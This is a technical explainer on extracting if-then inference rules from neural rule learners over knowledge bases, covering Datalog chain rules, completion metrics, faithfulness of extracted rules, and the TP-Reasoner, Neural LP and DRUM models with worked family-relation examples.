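# Reading Inference Rules from Neural Rule Learners over Knowledge Bases, and How Far to Trust Them

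## Knowledge bases, inference rules and three tests of an extracted rule

A knowledge base, also called a knowledge graph, is a set of facts about how things are related. Search engines, recommender systems and biomedical databases rely on knowledge bases, nearly all of which are incomplete. One way to fill the gaps is to apply if-then rules, which infer new facts from recorded ones. A neural rule learner combines a neural network trained on the facts in a knowledge base with a procedure that turns the trained parameters into written rules. These rules are appealing because a person can read them, but they may not accurately describe what the network has learned. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik complain in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* that researchers have mostly taken this accuracy for granted and usually judge extracted rules just by looking at them.

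### Facts and rules

A fact has the form relation(subject, object). The people, cities or films that it relates are entities. Take two facts: brother(carl, ann), meaning that Carl is Ann's brother, and mother(ann, dina), meaning that Ann is Dina's mother. Anyone who knows the English family words can add a third, uncle(carl, dina). The rule behind that step is

brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → uncle(x, z)

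where x, y and z are variables that can stand for any entity, and ∧ means "and". The conditions on the left are the antecedent, and the fact on the right is the consequent. Since the rule names no particular person, it goes on working when new families enter the knowledge base. In Datalog, the standard language for rules of this kind, a rule fires if its conditions match at least once, and further matches add nothing.

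The uncle rule is a chain rule because its conditions form a path from the first entity of the conclusion to the second, here from Carl through Ann to Dina. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Learning over Knowledge Graphs*, call these closed-path rules. They say that rule learners most commonly restrict themselves to rules of this form, because doing so reduces the search for rules to a search for paths. Adding the condition lives_in(x, w) would break the pattern, since w would not be on the path.

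The word "head" has three meanings in this literature. Logicians call the consequent of a rule its "head" and the antecedent its "body", while neural network researchers use "head" for one of several parallel modules in a network. *Learning Inference Rules with Neural TP-Reasoner* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses "reasoning heads" in the second sense, with each head meant to apply one rule. Many papers on knowledge graphs also call the first entity of a fact its head and the second its tail. The terms "antecedent", "consequent" and "reasoning head" avoid this ambiguity.

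### Predicting missing facts

Researchers mostly train and compare neural rule learners on knowledge base completion, the task of predicting missing facts. They hide some known facts and test whether the model can recover them. A hidden fact uncle(carl, dina) gives two queries, uncle(?, dina) and uncle(carl, ?). For each query, the model scores every entity as a possible answer, and the evaluation records the rank of the correct one. The usual "filtered" version first removes other answers already known to be correct, so ranking another known uncle of Dina above Carl does not lower the model's score.

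Two numbers summarise the ranks. Hits@10 is the share of queries whose right answer ranks in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank. If the right answers to three queries rank 1st, 4th and 20th, Hits@10 is two thirds and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.43. MRR rises most when a right answer moves to the very top, and hardly changes when one moves from 40th to 20th.

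Other studies treat completion as a yes-or-no decision, where the model predicts a fact if its score is above a threshold, β. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are correct, recall is the share of correct facts that the model predicts, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model with precision 0.8 and recall 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.62. This evaluation requires both true and false facts, but a knowledge base lists only true ones. Tena Cucala and colleagues therefore treat as false a random sample of unrecorded facts between entities at most three steps apart. They set β to the value with the best F1 on validation data.

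Some of those unrecorded facts may be true. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) point out in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* that the ranking measures also treat everything absent from the knowledge base as false, so a correct new prediction can count as a mistake.

Five datasets come up again and again in this literature.

- Kinship holds kin terms from the Alyawarra people of central Australia. It is small and dense: Chen and colleagues count 104 entities, 25 relations and 9,587 facts, which is nearly nine facts for every ten ordered pairs of people.
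- Family has everyday relations such as mother, brother and uncle. *DeepProofLog* (2025) gives its size as 3,007 entities, 12 relations and 19,845 facts.
- FB15k-237 covers people, places, films, sports teams and organisations, with facts from the Freebase knowledge base. It has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts.
- WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, with relations such as "is a kind of" and "has part". It has 40,943 entities but only 11 relations, and 86,835 training facts.
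- NELL-995 comes from the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that collected facts by reading web pages.

Smaller versions of the last three, labelled v1 to v4, are common in work on rule extraction. Their test entities do not appear in the training data, so a model cannot succeed by memorising facts about individual entities.

### Why a high score does not identify the rules

Suppose the knowledge base also records niece(dina, carl). A model can now answer uncle(?, dina) either by going through Dina's mother to her mother's brother or by reversing the niece fact. Carl ranks first either way, and the score is the same.

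Real benchmarks have had this problem on a large scale. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017), which introduced the rule learner Neural LP, notes that many relations in FB15k were easy to predict because the data also contained their inverses. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen created FB15k-237 by removing the inverse and near-duplicate relations from FB15k.

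That repair helps, but the general point still holds. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) ran AnyBURL, a program that mines rules without a neural network, on WN18RR and then discarded most of the rules. The full set of roughly 70,000 rules had an MRR of 0.496. The 1% of rules that got the most training facts right had 0.483, and just 64 rules reached 0.418. If a set of rules and a hundredth of it score almost alike, the score can't be used to identify which rules a system is using. This result concerns explicit rules, which can at least be inspected, whereas the rules a neural network uses are themselves in question.

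A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that a model respects logic. Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven models that represent entities or concepts as points or regions in a geometric space. They checked whether each model scored statements that follow from the knowledge base above undecided ones, and undecided ones above impossible ones. No model did so consistently, and ranking accuracy didn't predict which models came close.

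### Relations as matrices

A neural network works on numbers, so the facts have to become numbers first. The usual way is to put the entities in a fixed order and give each relation a square table, or matrix. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the relation holds from entity i to entity j, and 0 otherwise. For the family example:

```
          brother             mother              product
        ann carl dina       ann carl dina       ann carl dina
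ann      0   0    0          0   0    1          0   0    0
carl     1   0    0     ×    0   0    0     =    0   0    1
dina     0   0    0          0   0    0          0   0    0
```

Multiplying the two matrices follows the two-step path. The entry for (carl, dina) is a sum over every possible middle entity. Each term multiplies the entry for "Carl is this person's brother" by the entry for "this person is Dina's mother". Only Ann gives 1 × 1, so the sum is 1. All other entries in the product are 0, so the product is the uncle relation, as far as these two facts determine it. Multiplying by a third matrix would add a third step to the path, and transposing a matrix (flipping it along its diagonal) lets the path follow a relation backwards.

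A model can represent the entity in a query as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that entity's position. Multiplying the mother matrix by Dina's one-hot vector gives Ann's, and multiplying the brother matrix by Ann's gives Carl's. Yang and colleagues answer queries like uncle(?, dina) this way.

Because matrix multiplication sums over intermediate entities, it counts paths. In a family of four children, multiplying the sibling matrix by itself gives 2 for any two different children, one for each of the other children who links them. Datalog treats one match and two the same, but a network that adds up scores may well be sensitive to the difference.

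### Why train a network at all?

Programs such as AMIE and AnyBURL find rules by searching the facts directly. AMIE starts with a rule that has only a consequent and adds one condition at a time, dropping any version that accounts for too few of the known facts. AnyBURL starts from specific facts and generalizes. For example, it might take a random walk through the graph and find that Allen works for an airline with headquarters in New York and that Allen lives in New York. It replaces the names with variables to get the rule that people live where their employer has its headquarters, then estimates how often the rule is right. The rules are explicit from the start, although there are often millions of them.

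There are still three arguments for using a neural network. The first is that networks tolerate noise, while older inductive logic programming systems must fit every example exactly, so a few wrong facts can spoil their rules. This argument is weaker than it looks, because AMIE and AnyBURL, which only count how often a rule succeeds, tolerate noise too. Wu and colleagues also report that AnyBURL beats many models based on learned vectors at predicting missing facts.

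A better reason to blend relations is that it allows gradient training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces error. This can't be done with a choice between one relation and another, because there is nothing in between. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so 2, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A network can then apply a blend of roughly 79% brother, 11% mother and 11% niece, and training can shift the blend. The network learns which relations belong in a rule and how much weight to give the rule in the same process, whereas earlier systems had to alternate between the two.

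The last advantage of a differentiable rule learner is that it can be connected to other networks. Yang and colleagues gave theirs film questions written partly in ordinary English, and trained the word representations and the rules together. The drawback of these learners is that their rules are encoded in weights and have to be extracted.

### Three tests

An extracted rule can be good in three different ways, and papers in this area often slide from one to another.

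An extracted rule can be readable. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write that the rules of rule-learning systems are "expected to be humanly interpretable", which fairly describes the hope but isn't a measurement. A short rule over familiar words is usually readable. But one of the rules that Chen and colleagues extracted from their network on Kinship derives Rel21 from Rel16 and Rel15, which a reader can parse without knowing what it is about.

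An extracted rule can be true of the world, meaning that the consequent holds when the antecedent does. The uncle rule is true more or less by definition, but the rule about employers and headquarters is true of only some people, so truth here is a matter of degree. Rule miners estimate it by counting. If the antecedent of a rule matches 200 pairs of entities, and the knowledge base records the consequent for 120 of them, the rule's standard confidence is 0.6. This figure can be too low when the knowledge base is incomplete, since many of the other 80 conclusions may be true but unrecorded. AMIE therefore counts a missing fact against the rule only if the knowledge base has at least one fact with the same subject and relation. If 50 of the 80 have no such fact, they are excluded, and the confidence rises to 120/150, or 0.8. Both figures measure the rule against data, whereas the confidence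 that a neural rule learner attaches to a rule is usually a product of the learner's own weights.

A rule can also be true but almost useless. Eiter and colleagues kept the 1% of WN18RR rules with the highest confidence by AMIE's measure, and those rules could derive the right answer to only 6.2% of test queries.

Finally, a rule can be true of the model. Tena Cucala and colleagues defined this precisely. Extracted rules are sound if, on any set of facts, they derive only facts that the model also predicts. They are complete if, on any set of facts, they derive every fact that the model predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are faithful. For example, suppose a model predicts that someone is a person's uncle exactly when he is a brother of that person's mother or father. The rule for a mother's brother is sound but incomplete on its own. Adding the rule for a father's brother makes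 the set faithful. If a third rule made a mother's sister an uncle, the set would still be complete but no longer sound.

The phrase "on any set of facts" does a lot of work. A run on a benchmark can refute soundness with a single counterexample, but it can't establish it, and for that one needs a proof. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, treat faithfulness as what ensures that rules capture the reasons for a model's predictions. That may be asking a little too much of it. Faithful rules produce the same facts as the model, but the definition is silent about the steps by which the model gets there. (Other authors use "faithful" differently. Mashkova and Hoehndorf mean the ordering of scores described above.)

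The niece example shows that a rule can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a model predicts uncle(x, z) exactly when the knowledge base contains niece(z, x). The rule niece(z, x) → uncle(x, z) is readable and faithful to this model but false of the world, because aunts have nieces too. The mother's-brother rule is readable and true of the world but not faithful to the model. Given only brother(carl, ann) and mother(ann, dina), the rule derives uncle(carl, dina), while the model predicts nothing.

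Trained networks do end up with rules like the first. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) trained networks on LUBM, a synthetic dataset about universities. These networks pass numbers along the links between entities, and they averaged an F1 of about 92% over five training runs. One of the rules that proved sound for them has no conditions and says that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace this rule to the absence of links pointing to publications in the data.

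## One rule per reasoning head: the Tensor Product Reasoner

A rule is easiest to find in a trained network when it has a module to itself. Chen and colleagues designed the Tensor Product Reasoner, or TP-Reasoner, on this plan and presented it in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The network has many reasoning heads, each of which can hold one rule with one or two conditions. A reader extracts a rule by looking up which relations the head has selected. This procedure is about as direct as it could be, so complicated extraction can't explain any remaining doubts about TP-Reasoner's rules.

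### Facts as tensor products

The Tensor Product Reasoner is named after tensor product representations, a way of storing symbolic structures in vectors. Paul Smolensky, one of the model's five designers, proposed them in 1990. They preserve order, which is lost when vectors are simply added. If a network stores brother(carl, ann) by adding one vector each for brother, Carl and Ann, it gets the same sum for brother(ann, carl), so the sum doesn't show who is whose brother. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) makes the same point about sequences, where a plain sum doesn't distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Tensor product representations avoid this by combining each item with a vector for its position, a step called binding, before adding the results.

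Binding uses the tensor product, which for two vectors is the table of every entry of the first times every entry of the second. The tensor product of (2, 1) and (0, 3), written (2, 1) ⊗ (0, 3), has the rows (0, 6) and (0, 3). In the opposite order the rows are (0, 0) and (6, 3), so order now matters. A third vector turns the table into a three-dimensional block of numbers. TP-Reasoner stores each fact as a block of this kind, relation ⊗ subject ⊗ object, and stores the whole knowledge base as the sum of the blocks:

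```
H = brother ⊗ carl ⊗ ann  +  mother ⊗ ann ⊗ dina
```

Unbinding retrieves the facts from H. Each relation has an unbinding vector whose dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is 1 with that relation's own vector and 0 with every other relation's. If brother is (1, 0) and mother is (1, 1), the unbinding vector for brother is (1, −1), because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Applying it to H keeps carl ⊗ ann and cancels ann ⊗ dina. Brother's own vector would retrieve both pairs, because its dot product with mother is also 1. Unbinding vectors exist whenever the relation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires each vector to have at least as many entries as there are relations.

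Unbinding brother leaves the sum of subject ⊗ object over all pairs in that relation. With one-hot entity vectors, this sum is the brother matrix from the family example, and unbinding Carl from it answers the query brother(carl, ?).

*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) had already used these operations for inference on short stories in which John picks up an apple and walks from room to room. It expresses two rules as tensor operations. The first is that if the apple is where John is and John is in the kitchen, the apple is in the kitchen. The second is that things stay where they are from one moment to the next. The operations add each conclusion to the sum of known facts, and subtract a fact when the story includes a sentence like "John dropped the apple." The inference is exact, but people wrote the rules. Chen and colleagues added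 a way to choose the rules through training.

### What a reasoning head computes

A head that has learned the uncle rule, brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → uncle(x, z), unbinds brother from H to get one matrix and mother to get another. It then multiplies them to follow the path from Carl through Ann to Dina. The product of carl ⊗ ann and ann ⊗ dina is carl ⊗ dina scaled by the dot product of Ann's vector with itself, which is 1. If the two facts had different people in the middle, the dot product would be 0. The head then binds the result to its own output relation, here uncle, to produce uncle ⊗ carl ⊗ dina, a new fact in the same format as the old ones.

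Some rules need a relation to run backwards. If the knowledge base records child(dina, ann), that Dina is Ann's child, and not mother(ann, dina), the head has to transpose the matrix first:

```
            child                child, transposed
        ann carl dina             ann carl dina
ann      0   0    0                0   0    1
carl     0   0    0       →        0   0    0
dina     1   0    0                0   0    0
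```

The transposed matrix equals the mother matrix, so multiplying the brother matrix by it still puts a 1 in Carl's row and Dina's column. The rule is now brother(x, y) ∧ child(z, y) → uncle(x, z).

Each condition has an order switch, ω, between 0 and 1. The head uses ωT + (1 − ω)Tᵀ, where T is the unbound matrix and Tᵀ is its transpose. An ω of 1 keeps the order, 0 reverses it, and values in between blend the two directions. A length switch, λ, controls whether the second condition counts. Chen and colleagues write β for the order switches and α for the length switch, but this report uses ω and λ because β also denotes the prediction threshold.

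A reader fills in the rule from these six parameters. The last column of the table below gives the values that match the rule printed for head 160 of the trained model.

| Parameter | What it determines | Uncle rule | Head 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unbinding vector | relation in the first condition | brother | Rel16 |
| Second unbinding vector | relation in the second condition | mother | Rel15 |
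| Binding vector | relation in the conclusion | uncle | Rel21 |
| ω₁ | order in the first condition | 1 (kept) | 1 (kept) |
| ω₂ | order in the second condition | 1 (kept) | 0 (reversed) |
| λ | number of conditions | 0 (two) | 0 (two) |

All the heads work on H at once, and the model adds their outputs to H. The new H can go through the same heads again, allowing longer inferences. Suppose Dina has a daughter, Eva, and a second head has the rule uncle(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → great_uncle(x, z). The first pass produces uncle(carl, dina), and the second pass uses this to produce great_uncle(carl, eva), although no head has a rule with three conditions.

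In the version that Chen and colleagues trained, the vectors for relations and entities are all one-hot, which greatly simplifies the tensor products. For a knowledge base with 25 relations and 104 people, H is a stack of 25 matrices, one per relation, and unbinding a relation selects its matrix. Training adjusts only the heads, each of which has three lists of 25 weights, one per relation, and three switches. That makes 78 numbers per head and 15,600 for 200 heads, none of which is specific to any person.

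### The published formula adds the conditions

There is a problem with the equation that Chen and colleagues give for a head's output. If A₁ and A₂ are the matrices for the two conditions after the order switches, the equation amounts to

```
output = conclusion ⊗ (λ A₁ + (1 − λ) A₂)
```

This is a weighted average and does not multiply A₁ by A₂. But the accompanying text describes matrix multiplication as the step that chains the conditions, and an earlier equation in the paper gives the answer to a two-condition query as a matrix product.

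The difference is easy to see in the family example. With λ at one half, the two calculations give:

```
      brother × mother          average of brother and mother
        ann carl dina                 ann  carl dina
ann      0   0    0                    0    0   0.5
carl     0   0    1                   0.5   0    0
dina     0   0    0                    0    0    0
```

When bound to uncle, the average makes Carl the uncle of his sister Ann, and Ann the uncle of her daughter. It gives no support to uncle(carl, dina), the only conclusion that follows. Each condition contributes without the other, so the formula behaves like "or" instead of "and". Changing λ doesn't help, because the entry for Carl and Dina is 0 in both matrices. The paper's overview figure gives λ = 0 as the setting for a rule with two conditions, but at that value the formula drops the brother condition and makes every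 mother the uncle of her children.

The equation is probably a misprint for λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₁A₂. In that version, λ = 1 leaves only the first condition and λ = 0 chains the two, as the figure's caption describes. If the program instead added the two conditions, a printed rule that joins them would not describe what the reasoning head did, even if it had selected its relations cleanly.

### The Kinship experiment

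Chen and colleagues tested the model on Kinship. According to *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025), an ethnographer named Denham collected the data by photographing 104 Alyawarra speakers, showing each of them the pictures of the other 103, and asking for the kinship term for each person pictured. Chen and colleagues split the facts 6:2:1, as Yang and colleagues had. About 6,400 facts form the knowledge base that the rules can draw on, about 2,100 are training questions and about 1,100 are test questions.

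In training, the model receives two parts of a fact and has to predict the third, which can be a relation or a person. A penalty in the loss pushes each head's parameters towards one-hot values. The model had 200 heads, an average of eight for each relation that a rule could conclude, and was trained for 200 epochs.

The paper describes TP-Reasoner's Hits@10 as competitive with Neural LP's. Neural LP spreads its attention over many possible rules at once, and Yang and colleagues had measured its Hits@10 at 90.2% on Kinship with rules of up to two conditions. The other baseline, Iterative Structural Gradient, alternates between searching for rules and adjusting their weights. It scored 59.2% in the same test.

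The result is also indirect evidence that the program multiplied its matrices. A head that adds them can only copy a fact to the same pair or to the pair reversed, however many passes it makes. Denham asked each person for a term for each other person, so a pair rarely has a second recorded relation in the same direction. To recover a hidden fact from Carl to Dina, the head would therefore need the fact from Dina to Carl. Nine tenths of ordered pairs have a recorded fact and two thirds of the facts are in the knowledge base, so the reverse fact would be available for about 60% of test questions, or about 80% if the model could also use the training facts. For the other questions, a model that adds would have no fact to copy, so it probably could not come close to Neural LP's 90%.

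Hits@10 is a lenient measure of reasoning here, though, because ten places cover nearly a tenth of the people in the dataset. Johnson and colleagues list Neural LP's Hits@1, the share of queries whose right answer comes first, as only 16.7% on Kinship. The TP-Reasoner experiment measured only Hits@10, so matching Neural LP could mean that the right answer usually comes first or that it usually comes eighth. A model can also score well without rules. RotatE, which learns a vector for every entity and relation, reaches a Hits@10 of 93.2% in the same list.

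For the rules themselves, the evidence consists of two examples:

```
head 160:   Rel16(a, b) ∧ Rel15(c, b) → Rel21(a, c)
head 176:   Rel8(a, b)  ∧ Rel11(c, b) → Rel7(a, c)
```

Both rules have the same shape as brother(x, y) ∧ child(z, y) → uncle(x, z). Each infers how two people are related from how each is related to a third. The numbers stand for actual kinship terms. Johnson and colleagues worked with the original data and extracted a rule that predicted the term Agngiya with an F1 of 0.803. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their two rules are right, but one could find out by counting matches in the dataset, even without knowing what the numbers stand for.

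### The case for and against reading single heads

The main argument for reading rules from heads is that the architecture fixes what the parameters mean. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to guess how the vectors encode structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted an explicit tensor product representation to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with it and checked whether the network still behaved the same. It mostly did, both in small networks trained on lists and in large language models. They also edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the language model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. TP-Reasoner's designers built the tensor products in, so researchers only have to find out which relations each head selected.

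If a head's vectors are exactly one-hot and its switches are exactly 0 or 1, it can be read as only one rule, without rounding any weights. Few kinds of network can be read as clearly. Assuming that the program multiplies, such a head's output is the matrix product of the two relations named in the rule, bound to the relation in the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues don't show whether TP-Reasoner's heads reached this state. They write that the penalty pushes parameters to be "softly one-hot", but they print no parameter values, don't count how many of the 200 heads ended up close to one-hot, and don't explain how they chose heads 160 and 176. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on brother and 0.3 on sister can't be read as a single rule. Two clean heads would be weak evidence about the other 198 even if they had been picked at random, since two random picks would both be clean a quarter of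 the time if only half of the heads were. Authors who need an example for a short paper also have good reason to choose a tidy one.

Even if all 200 heads were perfectly one-hot, you couldn't predict the model's rankings by applying the complete list of rules as Datalog rules, for two reasons.

Matrix multiplication counts the paths to an answer, while Datalog only checks whether one exists. *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) shows that a Datalog rule is equivalent to multiplying relation matrices and then applying a step function, which turns every positive number into 1. TP-Reasoner's published equations have no step function, so extra paths raise a candidate's score. If one rule reaches a candidate answer through three different intermediate people, and two rules each reach a second candidate through one, the first candidate scores 3 and the second scores 2. The model ranks the second candidate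 lower, even though it looks better supported because two rules agree on it.

Repeated passes distort the scores further. On a second pass the brother and mother facts are still in H, so the uncle head adds another copy of uncle(carl, dina). After four passes the fact has a score of 4. The great-uncle head starts one pass later, but its inputs grow, so it adds 1, then 2, then 3, and great_uncle(carl, eva) reaches a score of 6. The longer inference gets the higher score, though neither rule would lead a reader to expect this. The paper doesn't specify how many passes the Kinship experiment used.

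One-hot parameters therefore determine what a head computes, but not how much its output contributes to the final ranking. A head may well duplicate another head's rule or always be outweighed by other heads. One-hot parameters also do not guarantee that the rule is true of the Alyawarra.

A better check would be to replace every head with its written rule and run the test again. Zhang and McCoy ran a similar substitution test on small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. They replaced the encoded sequence with a tensor product approximation, and the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

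The closest thing to such a check for rules on Kinship comes from Johnson and colleagues. Their rule learner, GLIDR, also chooses relations by softmax weights but allows conditions to branch and form loops. Over ten runs, the trained model averaged a Hits@10 of 93.1%, while the rules extracted from it reached 78.3%. Hits@1 fell from 73.5% to 61.7%. Scores dropped even though the extraction procedure could write "or" between relations when the weights didn't clearly favour one. So a model can do as well as Neural LP on this dataset and still lose about 15 points of Hits@10 when only its written rules are used. The penalty on mixed heads might make the loss smaller for TP-Reasoner, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the comparison.

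### Larger knowledge bases

Chen and colleagues end the workshop paper with plans to test larger datasets and more types of rules. No follow-up or replication under the model's name seems to have appeared, and Microsoft Research's record of the project lists only the workshop paper.

The size of H is one obstacle to a larger test. With one-hot vectors, H has 270,400 entries for Kinship but would have about 50 billion for FB15k-237, nearly all of them zero. Software can skip the zeros when H holds only the recorded facts, but every pass adds inferred facts and leaves fewer zeros to skip.

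Shorter vectors with many non-zero entries take up less room, but unbinding is no longer exact. Domingos calculates the error for the simplest case, in which a set of N objects is stored as the sum of random vectors with D entries each. Testing whether an object is in the set gives roughly 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of √(N/D). For 100 objects and vectors of 10,000 entries, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.5 almost never fails. With 400 entries, it rises to 0.5, and mistakes are common. The same method extends to facts and rules. To clean up the errors, Domingos suggests periodically extracting the inferred facts, applying a threshold and storing them again. Applying the threshold after every rule would also stop the path counts from building up.

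In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) tested summed tensor products on FB15k-237, using a learned 256-entry vector for each entity. Each relation becomes a 256 × 256 matrix, the sum of subject ⊗ object over its facts, so all 237 relations take about 15.5 million numbers. The model had an MRR of 0.307 on the standard test. For a second test, they removed 2,000 facts that a two-step path could replace and tried to recover half of them by multiplying the matrices for the two steps, which gave an MRR of 0.335. Chaining by matrix multiplication evidently still works at this scale, even with inexact vectors. But Shah and Zadrozny specified which two relations to multiply for each question, whereas TP-Reasoner has to learn that choice in training.

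## Many weighted rules from attention: Neural LP and DRUM

For each relation it predicts, Yang and colleagues' Neural LP produces one small set of weights that represents every possible chain rule up to a chosen length, with no separate module for each rule. Training doesn't push these weights towards one-hot values, because the designers wanted a distribution over rules and used the whole distribution to make predictions. A reader therefore has to multiply the weights out to get a list of rules with confidences, and can't look up the selected relations as in TP-Reasoner. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues showed in *DRUM* (2019) that some rules appear on such a list only because of the multiplication.

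### Swapping a sum for a product

Each rule has a confidence, α, between 0 and 1. A possible answer scores the sum of the confidences of all the rules that lead to it from the entity in the query. For rules with two conditions, and with M for a relation's matrix, the model would have to compute

```
sum over all pairs of relations j, k of   α(j,k) × M_j M_k
```

This needs a separate number for every possible rule. FB15k-237 has 474 relations, counting reversed versions, so for each relation the model has to predict, there are 224,676 possible rules with two conditions and about 106 million with three.

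Yang and colleagues avoid this by moving the sum inside the product:

```
( sum over j of a₁(j) M_j )  ×  ( sum over k of a₂(k) M_k )
```

Each bracket is a weighted sum of all the relations and needs only 474 weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives back every two-condition rule, each with confidence a₁(j) × a₂(k). The weights in each bracket come from a softmax, and machine learning researchers call such weights attention.

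The product contains only rules with exactly as many conditions as there are brackets. To allow shorter rules, Neural LP stores the result of every step and can go back to any of them:

```
u₀     = one-hot vector of the entity in the query
u_t    = (sum over k of a_t(k) M_k) × (b_t(0) u₀ + … + b_t(t−1) u_{t−1})     for t = 1, …, T
answer = b_{T+1}(0) u₀ + … + b_{T+1}(T) u_T
```

The a weights select relations and the b weights select among the stored results. A recurrent neural network, called the controller, produces both. It processes the steps in order and passes its state, a list of 128 numbers, from each step to the next. Its input at every step is the query's relation, and after the last step it receives an end marker. The a weights are a softmax of a linear function of the current state, and the b weights are a softmax of the dot products between the current state and each earlier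 one. Training maximises the logarithm of the right answer's score.

The controller never receives the entity in the query, so the weights are the same for Dina's uncles as for anyone else's. One list of rules per relation can therefore describe the model, and the model can handle new people and places. When Yang and colleagues tested on FB15k-237 with entities that were absent from training, Neural LP had a Hits@10 of 28%, compared with 0.5% for TransE, which learns a vector for each entity.

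### Extracting the rules by hand

Suppose that T is 2 and that a trained controller produces these weights for uncle:

| Step | Weights on relations | Weights on stored results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mother 0.6, niece reversed 0.4 | start 1 |
| 2 | brother 1 | start 0.2, step 1 0.8 |
| End | none | step 1 0.25, step 2 0.75 |

The extraction algorithm begins with an empty rule of confidence 1. At each step it collects the partial rules from all earlier steps and multiplies each rule's confidence by the weight on the step it came from. It then copies each partial rule once for every relation, adds that relation to the copy as a condition, and multiplies the copy's confidence by the relation's weight. Each new condition goes at the front because the model works backwards from Dina to her uncle.

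Step 1 turns the empty rule into "mother" with 0.6 and "niece reversed" with 0.4. Step 2 adds brother to three partial rules. The empty rule becomes "brother" with 0.2, "mother" becomes "brother, mother" with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "niece reversed" becomes "brother, niece reversed" with 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. At the end, the algorithm multiplies the results of step 1 by 0.25 and those of step 2 by 0.75:

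```
0.36   brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → uncle(x, z)
0.24   brother(x, y) ∧ niece(z, y)  → uncle(x, z)
0.15   mother(x, z)                 → uncle(x, z)
0.15   brother(x, z)                → uncle(x, z)
0.10   niece(z, x)                  → uncle(x, z)
```

Suppose the facts are brother(carl, ann), mother(ann, dina) and niece(dina, carl), and the query is for Dina's uncles. The list gives Carl a score of 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46 and Ann a score of 0.15, and the recurrence gives the same scores. The complete list is therefore an exact rewriting of the network's arithmetic, as long as one adds a rule's confidence once for every path that matches it.

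In practice the match is looser. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the complete list contains every possible rule, and someone has to cut it off at an extraction threshold, γ. Yang and colleagues also found that rescaling the stored vectors to length 1 sometimes helped training. With rescaling, the printed confidences are only approximate, because the rescaling factor depends on the entity in the query and the extraction algorithm leaves it out.

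The list also contains two wrong rules, under which mothers and brothers are uncles. The mother's-brother rule requires a large weight on "mother" in step 1. The final step then draws on step 1 to use the niece rule, which also brings in "mother" as a rule by itself.

### Mixed rules

Sadeghian and colleagues identified the general form of this problem. Take two correct rules for nephew:

```
son(x, y)     ∧ brother(y, z) → nephew(x, z)
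brother(x, y) ∧ nephew(y, z)  → nephew(x, z)
```

To represent both rules, a single product needs weight on son and brother in the first condition and on brother and nephew in the second. If all four weights are 0.5, each correct rule gets a confidence of 0.25, but so do two incorrect rules that mix their conditions. Son followed by nephew gives a great-nephew, and brother followed by brother gives a brother.

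```
        confidences from one product         confidences that would be right
               brother   nephew                     brother   nephew
son             0.25      0.25                       0.5       0
brother         0.25      0.25                       0         0.5
```

Choosing other weights doesn't solve the problem. If son has weight p and brother 1 − p in one condition, and brother has q and nephew 1 − q in the other, the correct rules get pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), and the mixtures get p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. The product of the two correct rules' confidences equals the product of the two mixtures' confidences, so at least one mixture always has at least as much confidence as the weaker correct rule. With p and q both at 0.9, the correct rules get 0.81 and 0.01, while each mixture gets 0.09.

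Sadeghian and colleagues prove that, for any length T, any two rules with T conditions from a single product are connected by a sequence of other rules. Each step changes one condition, and every rule in the sequence has at least the lower of the two original confidences. If the original rules differ in d conditions, the sequence contains at least d − 1 rules. The proof starts from each original rule and replaces its conditions, one at a time, with the relation that has the largest weight in that position. No replacement can lower the confidence, and both series of replacements end at the same highest-confidence rule, so joining them gives the sequence.

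Two three-condition rules with nothing in common therefore come with at least two more. Sadeghian and colleagues call the extra rules incorrect, which is right for their example, where only two rules are meaningful. The theorem is about the extra rules' confidence, not whether they are true. A single product also suits some relations. For example, a grandfather is the father of someone's father or mother. A product that puts all its weight on father in one condition, and half each on father and mother in the other, contains only those two rules.

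### DRUM's sum of products

DRUM adds up several products, each with its own weights:

```
sum over j = 1, …, L of   B(j,1) × B(j,2) × … × B(j,T)

where   B(j,i) = sum over k of a_{j,i}(k) M_k
```

L is the model's rank. Two products are enough for nephew. One puts all its weight on son and then brother, and the other on brother and then nephew, so both correct rules get a confidence of 1 and both mixtures get 0. Halving one weight in each product gives the 0.5s in the table above.

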